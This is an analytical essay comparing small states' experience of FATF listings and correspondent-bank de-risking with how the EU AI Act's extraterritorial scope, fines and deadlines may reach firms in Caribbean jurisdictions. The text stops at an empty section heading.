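# What small states' experience of financial de-risking predicts about foreign AI rules

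## How FATF lists and correspondent banking work

Small states (countries and self-governing territories with populations usually under about 1.5 million) apply many rules they did not help write. In finance, the most demanding come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. For more than two decades, governments in the Caribbean and elsewhere have turned those standards into law, hired people to enforce them and submitted to inspection. Over the same period, many of their banks lost the accounts at large foreign banks that islands use to pay for imports, some while their governments were doing what FATF asked. Bankers and officials call the large banks' withdrawal de-risking.

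Rules on artificial intelligence now arrive from outside in a similar way. The best known is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which binds companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU. If AI follows the pattern of finance, we should expect three effects. Small administrations would struggle with obligations whose cost does not shrink with the size of the country (capacity strain). Suppliers or buyers would abandon small markets that are not worth the effort (market exclusion). States that comply early and visibly would attract business from their neighbours (the compliance signal). How far these effects carry over depends on the mechanism. The financial one is unusual because banks, rather than FATF, close accounts and stop payments, acting under their own countries' laws and considering their own costs. FATF has no power to do either, or to fine a bank.

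### Members, regional bodies and the two tests

The G7 group of rich democracies set up FATF in 1989. It now has 40 members: 38 individual jurisdictions, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, according to the UK Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Some small countries are members, including Iceland and Luxembourg, but no independent Caribbean state is.

Caribbean governments instead take part through a regional body, the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF). It has its secretariat in Trinidad and some two dozen members, including Belize, Jamaica, Haiti and the British Virgin Islands. Eight similar bodies cover other parts of the world. A government that joins one commits itself to FATF's standards and agrees to be evaluated against them, but it is represented in FATF's own meetings mainly through the regional body's delegation. Including these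 bodies, FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions and observers in its global network. Roughly 40 members therefore decide the standards, and about five times as many governments have to carry them out.

The text consists of 40 Recommendations. Under them, a country should make money laundering a crime, make banks identify their customers, keep track of who really owns each company (the "beneficial owner"), run a financial intelligence unit that receives reports of suspicious transactions, and freeze the assets of people whom the United Nations has named as terrorists. They also cover lawyers, casinos, estate agents and cryptocurrency firms.

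Assessors apply two tests. For technical compliance, they check whether the required laws and institutions exist, and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each Recommendation. For effectiveness, they judge whether the system works by rating eleven "immediate outcomes", such as whether prosecutors bring money-laundering cases, as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

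The British Virgin Islands shows how wide that gap can be. The territory has fewer than 50,000 people and a very large business registering companies for foreigners. In October 2026 its junior minister for financial services, Lorna Smith, said on local radio that it complied with all 40 Recommendations, according to Virgin Islands News Online's *‘We're in a very good place’*. The territory had been on FATF's grey list since June 2025. Smith's statement may well be accurate, but the tasks FATF had left open were about practice and could not be completed by quickly passing a missing law. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), the statement of 19 June, the territory still had to supervise company agents, investment firms and crypto businesses according to risk; make sure that ownership records were accurate and punish those who broke the rules on them; get better reports of suspicious activity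 from its firms; pursue money-laundering cases systematically; and seize more criminal proceeds.

### From an evaluation to a listing, and off again

The grades come from a peer review called the mutual evaluation. Months before the assessors visit, the country submits its laws and regulations and a long written account of how it applies them. The assessors are officials on loan from other governments, with backgrounds in law, financial supervision and policing, and they read this material with help from the FATF or CFATF secretariat. They then spend about ten business days in the country, where they interview ministries, police, prosecutors, regulators and private firms and ask for evidence such as case files, inspection records and statistics on seizures. The country bears the burden of proof, so the assessors have no ground for a good rating on anything it cannot show to be working.

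For some months after that, the country contests ratings and outside reviewers comment on successive drafts. The finished report then goes to a plenary, the full meeting of the members, which can change a rating before adopting the text. Large countries go through the same procedure. The report on the United States, which FATF (2026) published jointly with CFATF and the Asia/Pacific regional body, is based on a March 2026 visit and covers both effectiveness and compliance with the Recommendations.

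Countries with poor grades can face a second review, which may lead to listing. Under the fourth-round evaluation rules, which lie behind most current listings, a country went forward for this review if, for example, 20 or more of its 40 technical grades fell in the bottom two categories, or if six or more of the eleven outcomes were rated low. (FATF revised these criteria in 2024.) The country then normally has about a year to fix the worst faults before FATF decides whether to list it. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea all joined the list in 2026, between 17 and 20 months after their evaluation reports were adopted, according to the dates in FATF's June 2026 statement.

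A listed country's government makes what FATF calls a high-level political commitment, agrees to an action plan of numbered tasks with deadlines, and reports on its progress at FATF's plenaries every February, June and October. When FATF thinks the country has substantially finished the plan, it makes an "initial determination" saying so and sends a team to check that the reforms are real and that the political will behind them is likely to last. FATF then removes the country from the list at a later plenary. It listed Monaco in June 2024, made the initial determination in June 2026, and removed Monaco at the end of that October, 28 months after listing it.

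Syria and Yemen finished their agreed plans in 2014, at least on paper, but were still on the list in June 2026 because FATF had judged it too dangerous to send anyone for the visit. Haiti has a milder version of the same problem. FATF credits it with continued progress during a security crisis, but Haiti has been on the list since June 2021, every deadline in its plan has passed, and six tasks remain.

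FATF has begun a fifth round of evaluations, and its June 2026 plenary adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye under the new rules. The round runs on a shorter cycle of about six years, sets deadlines for the main recommendations, and gives more weight to effectiveness, judged against the most important risks in each country. A small state can borrow a neighbour's statute or hire a consultant to draft one, but the new rules shift the work from drafting laws to building a record of inspections and convictions. A territory with very few financial-crime prosecutors will not build a record of convictions quickly.

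### Grey list, black list and the EU's list

FATF keeps two lists, and confusing them does a fair amount of harm. The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", names countries that have agreed to fix specific weaknesses. FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to them. In its June statement, FATF adds that its standards "do not envisage derisking" and asks governments to keep remittances and humanitarian money moving. The black list, officially "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", names three countries. FATF calls on all countries to apply enhanced due diligence to them (closer questions about who a customer is and where the money comes from) and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures that limit business with them. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which relays a notice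 from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and, for now, only enhanced due diligence for Myanmar.

What a bank must do about a grey-listed country depends on the law where the bank is located. As of February 2026, British regulations defined a "high-risk third country" as one on either FATF list, so a British bank had to apply enhanced checks to a customer in the British Virgin Islands even though FATF had not called for them. The October notice to American institutions was looser, advising them to consider FATF's stance when reviewing their obligations and policies. Regulators in small states also pass on the pressure. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages licensees to weigh the grey list in their risk assessments, while noting that FATF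 does not call for enhanced checks. Economists disagree about how much listing affects a country's payments and investment.

The European Union keeps its own list. According to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*, it takes FATF's lists as a baseline and adds countries based on the Commission's own assessments. The EU list has no milder grey category, and banks and other gatekeepers in the EU must by law apply increased checks to business involving any country on it. The version that took effect in January 2026 has 26 names, including three Caribbean islands or territories: the British Virgin Islands, Haiti, and Trinidad and Tobago. Trinidad and Tobago has been on the EU list since March 2018 and is on neither FATF list. Politics can delay the EU's revisions. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission updates list of high-risk EU countries*, they were held up for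 more than a year after the European Parliament objected in April 2024 to removing the United Arab Emirates. The list covers only "third countries", which excludes EU members, so Bulgaria was never on it during its three years on FATF's grey list.

At its latest plenary, in October 2026, FATF removed four countries from its grey list, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*. It added none, so the total fell from 22 to 18, according to *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. With Monaco removed, the British Virgin Islands is the only small state left on the list, in the sense used here, and its government expects to be off by June 2027. Two other Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF) members remain listed but are too large to count as small states: Haiti, which has more than eleven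 million people, and Venezuela, in South America.

The list is short, and most Caribbean banks that worry about their foreign accounts operate in countries that FATF does not currently list. They worry because of how dollar payments travel.

### One payment from Belize to Miami

Suppose an importer in Belize City owes a supplier in Miami US$40,000 for refrigeration parts. The importer's money is in Belize dollars, which trade at a fixed rate of two to one US dollar and which the supplier does not want. The importer's bank has no branch in the United States and no direct access to the American payment system, but it has a dollar account at an American bank. The American bank is the correspondent, the Belizean bank is the respondent, and the account is a correspondent account. Suppose the account holds US$3 million.

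1. The importer hands in the invoice and asks for a transfer. The Belizean bank, which knows this customer, checks that the purchase makes sense for the business and compares the names on the invoice with sanctions lists. It then takes BZ$80,000 and a fee out of the importer's account.
2. The Belizean bank sends a payment message to its correspondent, usually over the SWIFT network. The message gives the amount, the importer, the supplier, the supplier's bank and perhaps a line on the purpose.
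3. Software at the correspondent screens the message for names under sanctions and for patterns that suggest laundering. If something matches, even a common surname, the payment stops while staff write to Belize with questions. If nothing does, the correspondent deducts US$40,000 from the Belizean bank's account, leaving US$2.96 million, and sends the same sum to the supplier's bank through an American payment system such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire.
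4. The Miami bank screens the payment once more and credits the supplier.

The Belizean bank now owes its customer BZ$80,000 less, and its American correspondent owes the Belizean bank US$40,000 less, which is the same amount. No cash has crossed a border. Tourists' card payments to hotels, export earnings and money sent home by relatives abroad refill the dollar account. Much of this money arrives through the same correspondent, so closing the account cuts off dollar income as well as dollar spending.

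The most important check happens before any of these steps. The correspondent reviews the Belizean bank's owners, customers and controls, and the quality of supervision in Belize, when it opens the account and at intervals afterwards. American law requires this kind of due diligence on accounts for foreign banks. A compliance officer in New York who has never been to Belize can draw on FATF's work by reading the country's mutual evaluation report and checking whether the country is on a list. Belize is on neither FATF list, which helps, but the officer still has to do the review and defend it later if an examiner asks.

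The correspondent also takes a risk, because it handles the importer's money without knowing the importer. FATF's guidance does not require it to investigate its customers' customers, so it relies on the Belizean bank to vet them. But if the importer turns out to be a front for someone under American sanctions, the correspondent can face a civil penalty even if it did not know, and regulators can punish it separately if its monitoring was poor. American authorities have much more power over the American bank than over the Belizean one, which answers to its own supervisor in Belize. Penalties against large banks have run to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

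The importer pays the transfer fee and often an unfavourable margin on the currency. The Belizean bank pays its correspondent for the account and for each payment, and also pays for the staff and software needed to satisfy the correspondent. The correspondent pays for the review and risks a penalty, in return for fees that may come to some tens of dollars on a transfer like this one. More payments bring in more fees but hardly raise the cost of the review. The correspondent's contract usually lets it end the relationship on notice without giving a reason. The importer then has nobody to complain to, because it has no contract with the American bank and may never have heard of it.

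### What counts as de-risking

De-risking means ending or restricting business with a whole class of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each one. For example, an American bank is de-risking if it closes the accounts of every bank in Belize because the region is no longer worth the trouble, without judging each respondent bank individually. In the June statement, FATF likewise describes de-risking as "cutting-off entire classes of customers" and contrasts it with the risk-based approach that its standards require.

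Several other events look much the same to an importer. One is a sanction, a legal prohibition that leaves the bank no choice. Sanctions and FATF listings overlap only in part. Of the 25 jurisdictions on the two FATF lists in February 2026, HM Treasury counted nine that were also subject to British financial sanctions measures. The nine included Haiti but not the British Virgin Islands, so a British bank that refused a company from the British Virgin Islands that month was making a business decision, even if it told the company otherwise.

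Refusing a single risky customer is not de-risking. If the correspondent investigates one Belizean bank, finds that it cannot explain where a large depositor's money came from, and closes that bank's account while keeping those of other Belizean banks, the system has worked as intended. The bank's other customers still lose the payments that went through that account.

Foreign banks have also been selling their Caribbean branches. Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, sold its Belize subsidiary to the parent of a local competitor in 2021. Such sales are different from de-risking, though the two are often conflated in reports. The bank changes owners, but its customers keep their accounts, and the buyer continues making payments if it has its own correspondent. A sale and de-risking can be connected, since a local owner may find it harder than a Canadian parent would to get or keep an account in New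 York.

These distinctions are hard to apply to the data. Correspondent banks rarely explain why they close an account, and one that calls an account unprofitable may mean that compliance costs made it so. Under the definition used here, the closure is ordinary commerce if the bank weighed that respondent's costs and risks, and de-risking if it rejected the country as a whole. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened, so counts of closed accounts, which make up much of the evidence on how far banks withdrew and why, include both kinds of closure.

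Small, open, dollar-dependent economies are the most exposed to these pressures. They import much of their fuel, food and medicine and pay for it in a currency they cannot issue. Many also fix their own currency to the dollar, so they need a steady supply of dollars to keep the rate credible. They have few banks, each sending a modest number of payments, and a correspondent spends about as much on reviewing a respondent that sends 3,000 payments a year as on one that sends many times that number. A bank in a large economy that loses one correspondent can move its payments to another within days, but a bank in Belize may have only one or two. While it looks for a replacement, it has to route its payments through another bank that still has a correspondent account, which charges more and adds another round of compliance questions.

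## How a foreign rule comes to bind a small state

American rules strongly affect whether an importer in Belize City can pay a supplier in Miami, even if the importer has broken no American law. This is an example of extraterritorial reach, which is a rule's effect on people, firms or governments outside the territory of whoever made it. The term covers at least four mechanisms, and a small state has far more choice under some than under others.

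### Four routes

The most direct way for a foreign rule to bind a small state is through a law that covers conduct abroad. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, prosecutors can charge a foreign company over a bribe it paid in a third country, as long as the company does some of its business in Britain. The effect of such a law depends on how far the country that passed it can enforce a penalty. If the company keeps no money, property or staff where a British court can reach them, a conviction achieves little.

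A government can instead set conditions for selling in its market, which foreign companies can avoid by staying out. The law professor Anu Bradford named the European version the Brussels effect and described it at length in a 2020 book of that title. She argues that EU rules spread because companies that want European customers often find it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product. When the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging port, Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide, including in countries with no rule about chargers.

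Bradford expects this only when five conditions hold. The market has to be large enough that firms will not give it up. The regulator needs the staff and legal powers to enforce its rules. It has to choose strict rules, since a product that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. The rules have to apply to something that cannot easily move outside the regulator's jurisdiction, such as consumers. And firms must find it impractical, for legal, technical or cost reasons, to treat their European business separately, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

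A foreign rule has a *de facto* effect when companies change their worldwide practice on their own, and a *de jure* effect when other governments then copy the rule into law. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how the first could lead to the second in a small economy. Exporters that have already paid to meet the EU's AI rules could lobby for the same rules at home, so that their local competitors have to pay as well.

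Finance fits poorly with the condition that the regulated thing cannot move. Capital moves easily, so Bradford expects European rules on capital to have little influence abroad. If market access had been the only force spreading anti-money-laundering rules, they should have driven illicit money, and some legitimate money, to whichever jurisdiction had the weakest checks. But the rules spread to almost every country, so another force must have been involved.

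The political scientist Julia Morse gives the best-known account of how such rules come to bind in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021). An international body publishes a list of countries that fall short of its standards. It cannot punish them, but banks and investors treat the list as a guide to risk, and they charge more for dealing with a listed country or stop dealing with it. This hurts local banks and businesses, which press their government to get off the list, and the government passes the laws the standards require. Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement. Her estimate of its size is disputed. The mechanism works only if private firms have some reason to act on the list, such as fear of their own regulators, and the listed country cannot do without those firms. An island that buys its fuel in dollars cannot ignore a listing, though a large economy with few foreign banking ties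 might.

The remaining route is control over a supply that others need. Most dollar payments pass through banks that American authorities supervise, so Washington can interfere with a deal between two foreigners by giving an order to a bank in New York. US export controls on advanced AI chips also depend on control over a needed supply. This route can bind a state that doesn't want to sell anything, as long as it wants to keep receiving the supply.

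### Which of these FATF uses, and why small states give in

FATF's instrument is its public list. FATF has no market to offer or withhold, and no statute that governs anyone's conduct. But the list would be much weaker without two of the other mechanisms. National governments write it into their own law, as Britain did by treating every listed country as a "high-risk third country". And the banks that read the list control the supply of dollar accounts, which small economies cannot replace. Bradford's market-access mechanism plays little part.

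That doesn't explain why a government passes the laws when it does, because many governments adopted the standards before anyone had listed their countries. J. C. Sharman, a political scientist who has studied small offshore centres, offered three explanations in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008): coercion, imitation and competition.

Nauru is the clearest case of coercion. The Pacific island has just over 10,000 people, and around 2000 it had licensed about 400 banks with no physical presence there. FATF blacklisted it in 2000 and called for countermeasures at the end of 2001. Nauru abolished the banks, and FATF dropped the countermeasures in 2004 and removed the island from the list in 2005. Imitation works less visibly. A government adopts the standard laws because respectable states have them, even if its economy runs on cash and its new financial intelligence unit has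 little to analyse. Competition particularly affects offshore centres, whose officials worry that investors will move to a rival with a better reputation.

In practice the three mechanisms are hard to separate, since the threat of being blacklisted makes copying look prudent and a good reputation more valuable. Sharman found little sign that governments adopted the rules because of evidence that they reduced crime at a reasonable cost.

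For AI, imitation is the most likely of the three at present. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the EU's data-protection law as a widely accepted model for other countries and attributes a similar influence to the AI Act. It also reports critics' doubts that such laws suit countries with different social norms, different economies and much weaker enforcement agencies. Nobody appears to have threatened a Caribbean government for lacking an AI law, so a parliament that copies the Act is choosing to do so, whereas Nauru had little choice.

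### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act sets conditions for selling in the EU and also explicitly covers conduct abroad. A firm's duties under the Act depend mainly on whether it is a provider or a deployer. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. It defines a deployer as one that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes.

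Two provisions in Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets the law's scope, can apply to a company in a small island state. One covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or supply a system there for first use, wherever the provider is based. A company in Bridgetown that sells a CV-ranking tool to employers in Dublin therefore has the same basic duties as a competitor in Paris. These duties are an ordinary condition of market access, and the company can avoid them by not selling in the EU.

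The other heading covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if the system itself never enters Europe. Lawmakers were worried about outsourcing. *Recital 22* describes a European company that hires a foreign one to do work involving a high-risk system, sends it data and gets back the results. Without this clause, an employer could avoid the Act by running the software in another country and bringing back only the results.

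The article applies where output "is used" in the EU, while the recital says "intended to be used" there. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) called the difference material when the Act was still in draft, and both phrases remain in the final text. The recital's wording would leave a firm outside the Act if it never meant its output to reach Europe, but under the article alone, a customer could bring the firm within the Act by forwarding an email. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that developers therefore have to guess where a system's results will end up while they are still building it.

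Falling within the Act's scope often has few consequences, because the duties depend on risk. The Act bans a few practices. It imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, which are either parts of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) or systems for sensitive purposes in eight areas, including recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). Some others, such as chatbots, must be identified as AI, and the rest face almost no duties. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials preparing the proposal estimated that 85% of systems would fall into this last group.

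### The representative, the fines and the dates

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before making a high-risk system available there. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 22*, the representative checks that the provider has done the required paperwork, keeps copies for ten years, and answers to the authorities on the provider's behalf. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, adds that authorities can restrict or ban the system of a provider that fails to appoint a representative, and that they can also fine representatives. A small provider therefore has to find a European firm willing to represent it. Somewhat like a correspondent bank, that firm earns a fee but takes on some liability. The duty applies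 to providers that make a system available on the EU market, so on a plain reading it does not cover a foreign company that only sends results to Europe.

The fines have three tiers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Chapter XII* gives as amended. Each is a ceiling, and for a large company the higher of the two figures counts:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice;
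- up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties of providers, deployers and representatives;
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information.

For small and medium-sized firms, the ceiling is the lower figure. An independent company in Kingston with 120 staff and a turnover of €5 million therefore faces a middle-tier ceiling of €150,000 rather than €15 million. An outsourcing company with 600 staff and €15 million in turnover is too large to count as small or medium-sized, but it fits the "small mid-cap" category that the EU added in 2026, so its middle-tier ceiling is also the lower figure, €450,000. The mid-cap concession does not cover banned practices, for which the same company could in theory be fined €35 million, more than twice its annual turnover. Authorities must consider a firm's size when they set a fine, so one that large is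 hard to imagine.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The Commission itself can fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Non-European makers also need a representative, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. These rules will mostly affect small states through their suppliers.

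The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on the delay in May 2026. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The main steps are now as follows, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its answers to frequent questions.

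| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
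| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, including medical devices |

The amending law attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to the late appointment of national authorities. EU governments had struggled to set up the regulators that the Act requires, even with two years' notice and the Commission's help. The change is also easy to miss outside the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), a guide for African banks and technology firms published in October, still says that high-risk duties began that August.

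### Three cases

Suppose a retailer in Germany pays an outsourcing company in Kingston, Jamaica, to screen applications for jobs in its German shops. The company runs the CVs through a licensed AI tool and sends back a shortlist. The company uses the tool in Jamaica, but the retailer uses the shortlist in Germany, so the EU AI Act covers the company as a foreign deployer. The example in the Act's recital is nearly the same. Jamaica, with about 2.8 million people, is larger than a small state as defined here, but many smaller islands compete for this work.

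Recruitment is a high-risk use, even if a person reads every CV afterwards. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). From December 2027 the company will therefore have to assign competent people to oversee the tool and make sure applicants know about it, among other duties.

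If the company builds its own CV-sifting agent on top of a general-purpose model, it counts as a provider, according to Data Protection Report. It would have to run a risk-management system, keep logs, show that its data are sound, register the system in an EU database and write instructions for its users. Building such an agent may well be the cheapest option for a small firm, but it brings the heavier legal role.

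Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned most uses of AI to read emotions at work, and the Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. A call centre that uses AI to score German applicants' moods in recorded video interviews is already exposed to the Act's highest tier of fines.

A German regulator would struggle to collect a fine in Kingston. It could much more easily fine the retailer, which has duties of its own and property in Germany. The retailer will probably protect itself by contract. Okoro and Radeljić list the demands that suppliers outside the EU can face as a result: procurement questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses, a duty to report incidents, and indemnities. They treat this contractual exposure as separate from legal exposure, because a supplier can face these demands even when the Act does not apply to it. American authorities reach the bank in Belize in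 much the same way, through its correspondent bank.

The answer becomes uncertain if the retailer is instead hiring for its own support desk in Kingston and a personnel manager in Munich reads the shortlist. The output is used in the EU, so the case fits the article's wording. But the recital's stated aim is to protect people located in the EU, and every applicant is in Jamaica. Okoro and Radeljić list the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need careful interpretation.

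The Cayman Islands have fewer than 100,000 people and one of the world's largest investment-fund industries. Fund administrators there keep a fund's books, value its shares and check investors' identities. An administrator might use AI to flag suspicious investors and to draft monthly reports, some of which go to a pension fund in the Netherlands. If the Dutch fund relies on those reports, the administrator is probably within the scope of the EU's AI Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers even a system that a foreign company builds purely for its own internal use, if the company shares the output in the EU.

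This creates very few duties for the administrator. Valuing a fund is not on the high-risk list, and Okoro and Radeljić note that anti-money-laundering monitoring does not become high-risk merely because a financial institution does it. The administrator has to avoid the banned practices, support AI literacy among its staff, and tell investors if a chatbot is answering their questions. FATF's standards, by contrast, set detailed duties for screening the same investors, and FATF grey-listed the whole territory from 2021 to 2023. So the industry most burdened by foreign financial rules is, for now, only lightly burdened by the foreign AI rule. A neighbouring firm that scored the creditworthiness of German borrowers, or priced life insurance for them, would face much heavier duties under the AI rule.

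A hospital in Bridgetown, Barbados, uses an American company's model to sort emergency patients by urgency. The hospital is not based in the EU, sells nothing there and uses the model's output only in Barbados, so the EU AI Act does not apply to it, even though the Act classes emergency triage as a high-risk use. The Act also covers affected people only if they are in the EU, so a patient in Bridgetown whom the model wrongly ranks as low priority has no claim under it. The patient and the hospital can rely only on Barbadian law and the hospital's contract with the American company.

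An exception arises if the hospital treats a tourist from Munich and emails an AI-written summary to a doctor there, because somebody in the EU is then using the output. The hospital might reply that it builds its records for Barbados and that the email was incidental, but this defence is weaker under the article's wording than under the recital's. It is hard to believe any authority would pursue such a case, but a cautious lawyer in Bridgetown cannot rule it out from the text.

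### Judging countries and judging firms

In all three cases, neither the firm's nationality nor the quality of its government made a difference. The AI Act differs from the financial regime mainly in that it judges AI systems and the firms that make or use them, whereas FATF judges countries. If FATF's assessors find that the British Virgin Islands does not seize enough criminal proceeds, every company in the territory shares the consequences, however good its own conduct. Under the AI Act, the call centre in Kingston can meet its duties whether or not Jamaica has an AI law or a regulator, and it is not held responsible if a competitor breaks the rules.

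For governments, this removes the pressure that worked on Nauru. The Act does not require Barbados to pass a law or pay for a regulator, so any strain on its administration comes from what it decides to do. But governments can also do less to fix the problem. A finance minister can get a country off the grey list by completing an action plan, but no such plan would make a Jamaican firm's software compliant. Individual companies, some of them tiny, bear the cost.

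Market enforcement in Morse's sense needs a list that names countries as deficient, so that banks or buyers treat everyone in them as a risk. FATF publishes such a list, but no official body seems to publish a similar one for AI. The International Monetary Fund does score about 170 economies on their readiness for AI, including their skills, infrastructure and regulation. Investors can learn something from a low score, but it triggers no extra checks and no law refers to it. US export controls also sort countries, but by security risk, not by how well they regulate AI.

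The closest European equivalent concerns personal data. The European Commission decides which countries protect data well enough for companies to send it there freely, and it has approved several very small places, including Andorra, Jersey and the Faroe Islands. A call centre in a country without approval can still receive German CVs, but normally only under special contract clauses. An AI business can therefore still be affected by a judgement on its country, though under data protection law rather than AI law.

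Under the AI Act, the country matters in two narrow cases. Foreign police forces that cooperate with European ones are exempt only if their country offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The country also matters for notified bodies, the independent laboratories or auditors that must certify some high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 39*, a body outside the EU can do this work if it meets the EU's requirements, or an equivalent level, and its country has an agreement with the EU. Even a competent testing firm in Port of Spain therefore cannot qualify unless its government has signed such an agreement.

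This could in principle shut small states out, since Brussels has little reason to negotiate with an island that has one or two candidate laboratories. For now, it will affect few of them. The 2026 amending law describes biometric systems as the only Annex III uses for which such bodies are relevant, so the maker of a recruitment tool assesses its own system. A company that builds AI into medical devices or identifies people by their faces would have to pay a body in Europe, or in a country with an agreement.

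Judging firms individually does not fully protect a country from being treated as a block. Correspondent banks can drop a country that FATF has not listed, and a European buyer could likewise decide that checking suppliers in a small, unfamiliar jurisdiction costs more than it is worth. Without a list, though, the buyer would have no official prompt to avoid the country, and no regulator would ask why it had ignored one.

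### Is the Brussels effect weaker for AI?

The Barbadian hospital might still benefit from European rules if its American supplier applies them everywhere. Whether suppliers will do this is the most contested part of the subject.

The doubters begin with the Act's territorial scope, which *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found, from the draft, to be narrower than that of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, and therefore less favourable to spreading. They can also cite the GDPR's own record. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) tested 525 popular websites from several countries and counted their connections to companies that track users. The sites made 50.5% fewer of these connections when the visitor was in Germany or Spain than when the visitor was outside the EU, so the law works, but largely for Europeans. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every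 country, and many of the rest confined them mainly to the EU. The paper calls this a "Brussels shield", in contrast to the Brussels effect. A website can detect where a visitor is and adjust instantly, so Bradford's condition of non-divisibility fails.

Evidence on the AI Act itself is thinner. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) searched the privacy documents of companies that make language models and found that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the Act. But privacy policies are an unlikely place to mention it, because the Act's duties for model makers concern technical documentation, copyright and summaries of training data, and they had been in force for only about three months when the study appeared. The study also found that these companies still use the GDPR's vocabulary worldwide, which gives some support to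 Bradford's argument.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) makes a different complaint, that companies' compliance should not be treated as proof that European values deserve to govern elsewhere. Governments that were not among the FATF members who wrote its standards would recognise this complaint. But it concerns whether the EU ought to have this influence rather than how much it has.

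*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* also gives the main reply to the doubters, which is that many earlier EU rules had a reach about as limited as the draft Act's, and companies still applied them abroad. Scope is only one of several influences, and the cost of running two versions may matter more. Training a large model is so expensive that few companies would train a separate one for Europe, so whatever the Act changes in the model itself will probably reach Bridgetown. But requirements for a particular use, such as a chatbot notice, logs or instructions for human overseers, are about as easy to switch off by country as a cookie banner, so the hospital may well get the European model without them.

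Two of Bradford's other conditions have also weakened since the Act passed. The EU postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for AI inside regulated products. It also softened the duty on AI literacy, and the authorities meant to enforce the Act were set up late. A company deciding in 2026 whether to build one worldwide compliance process has less reason to hurry than in 2024.

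This argument hardly matters for the call centre in Kingston, because the Act reaches it through the German retailer and would do so even if no American company changed its software outside Europe.

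## Capacity strain in small administrations

Capacity strain arises when applying a foreign rule takes a certain number of officials, laws and institutions, however few people live in the country. This fixed work is part of what makes a rule burdensome. Suppose a government needs ten people to deal with AI, including lawyers, engineers and someone to attend international meetings. That would be one official for every 8,900 residents in the Cayman Islands, which has 89,000 people, but one for every 45 million in the European Union, which has about 450 million.

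The EU employs far more than ten people on AI, because some of the work grows with the market. The cost per resident is F/N + v, where F is the fixed cost, N is the number of residents and v is the extra cost that each resident adds. In a large country F/N is close to zero, while in a very small one it can be most of the cost. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* puts the EU's allocation for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at roughly €1 billion, a little over €2 per resident. At that rate the Cayman Islands would have about €200,000, enough for perhaps two or three of the ten officials.

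Population is an imperfect measure of administrative capacity. Cayman collects fees from its fund industry that a fishing island with as many people could not, so it can afford more regulators. But it still has to find them among its 89,000 people or recruit them abroad.

Much of the work FATF requires is the same whatever the size of a country's financial sector. A country with three banks needs fewer inspectors than one with three thousand, but both need the statutes, a financial intelligence unit, records of who owns each company, and a written case for the assessors covering all 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes.

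### Strain, poverty and unwillingness

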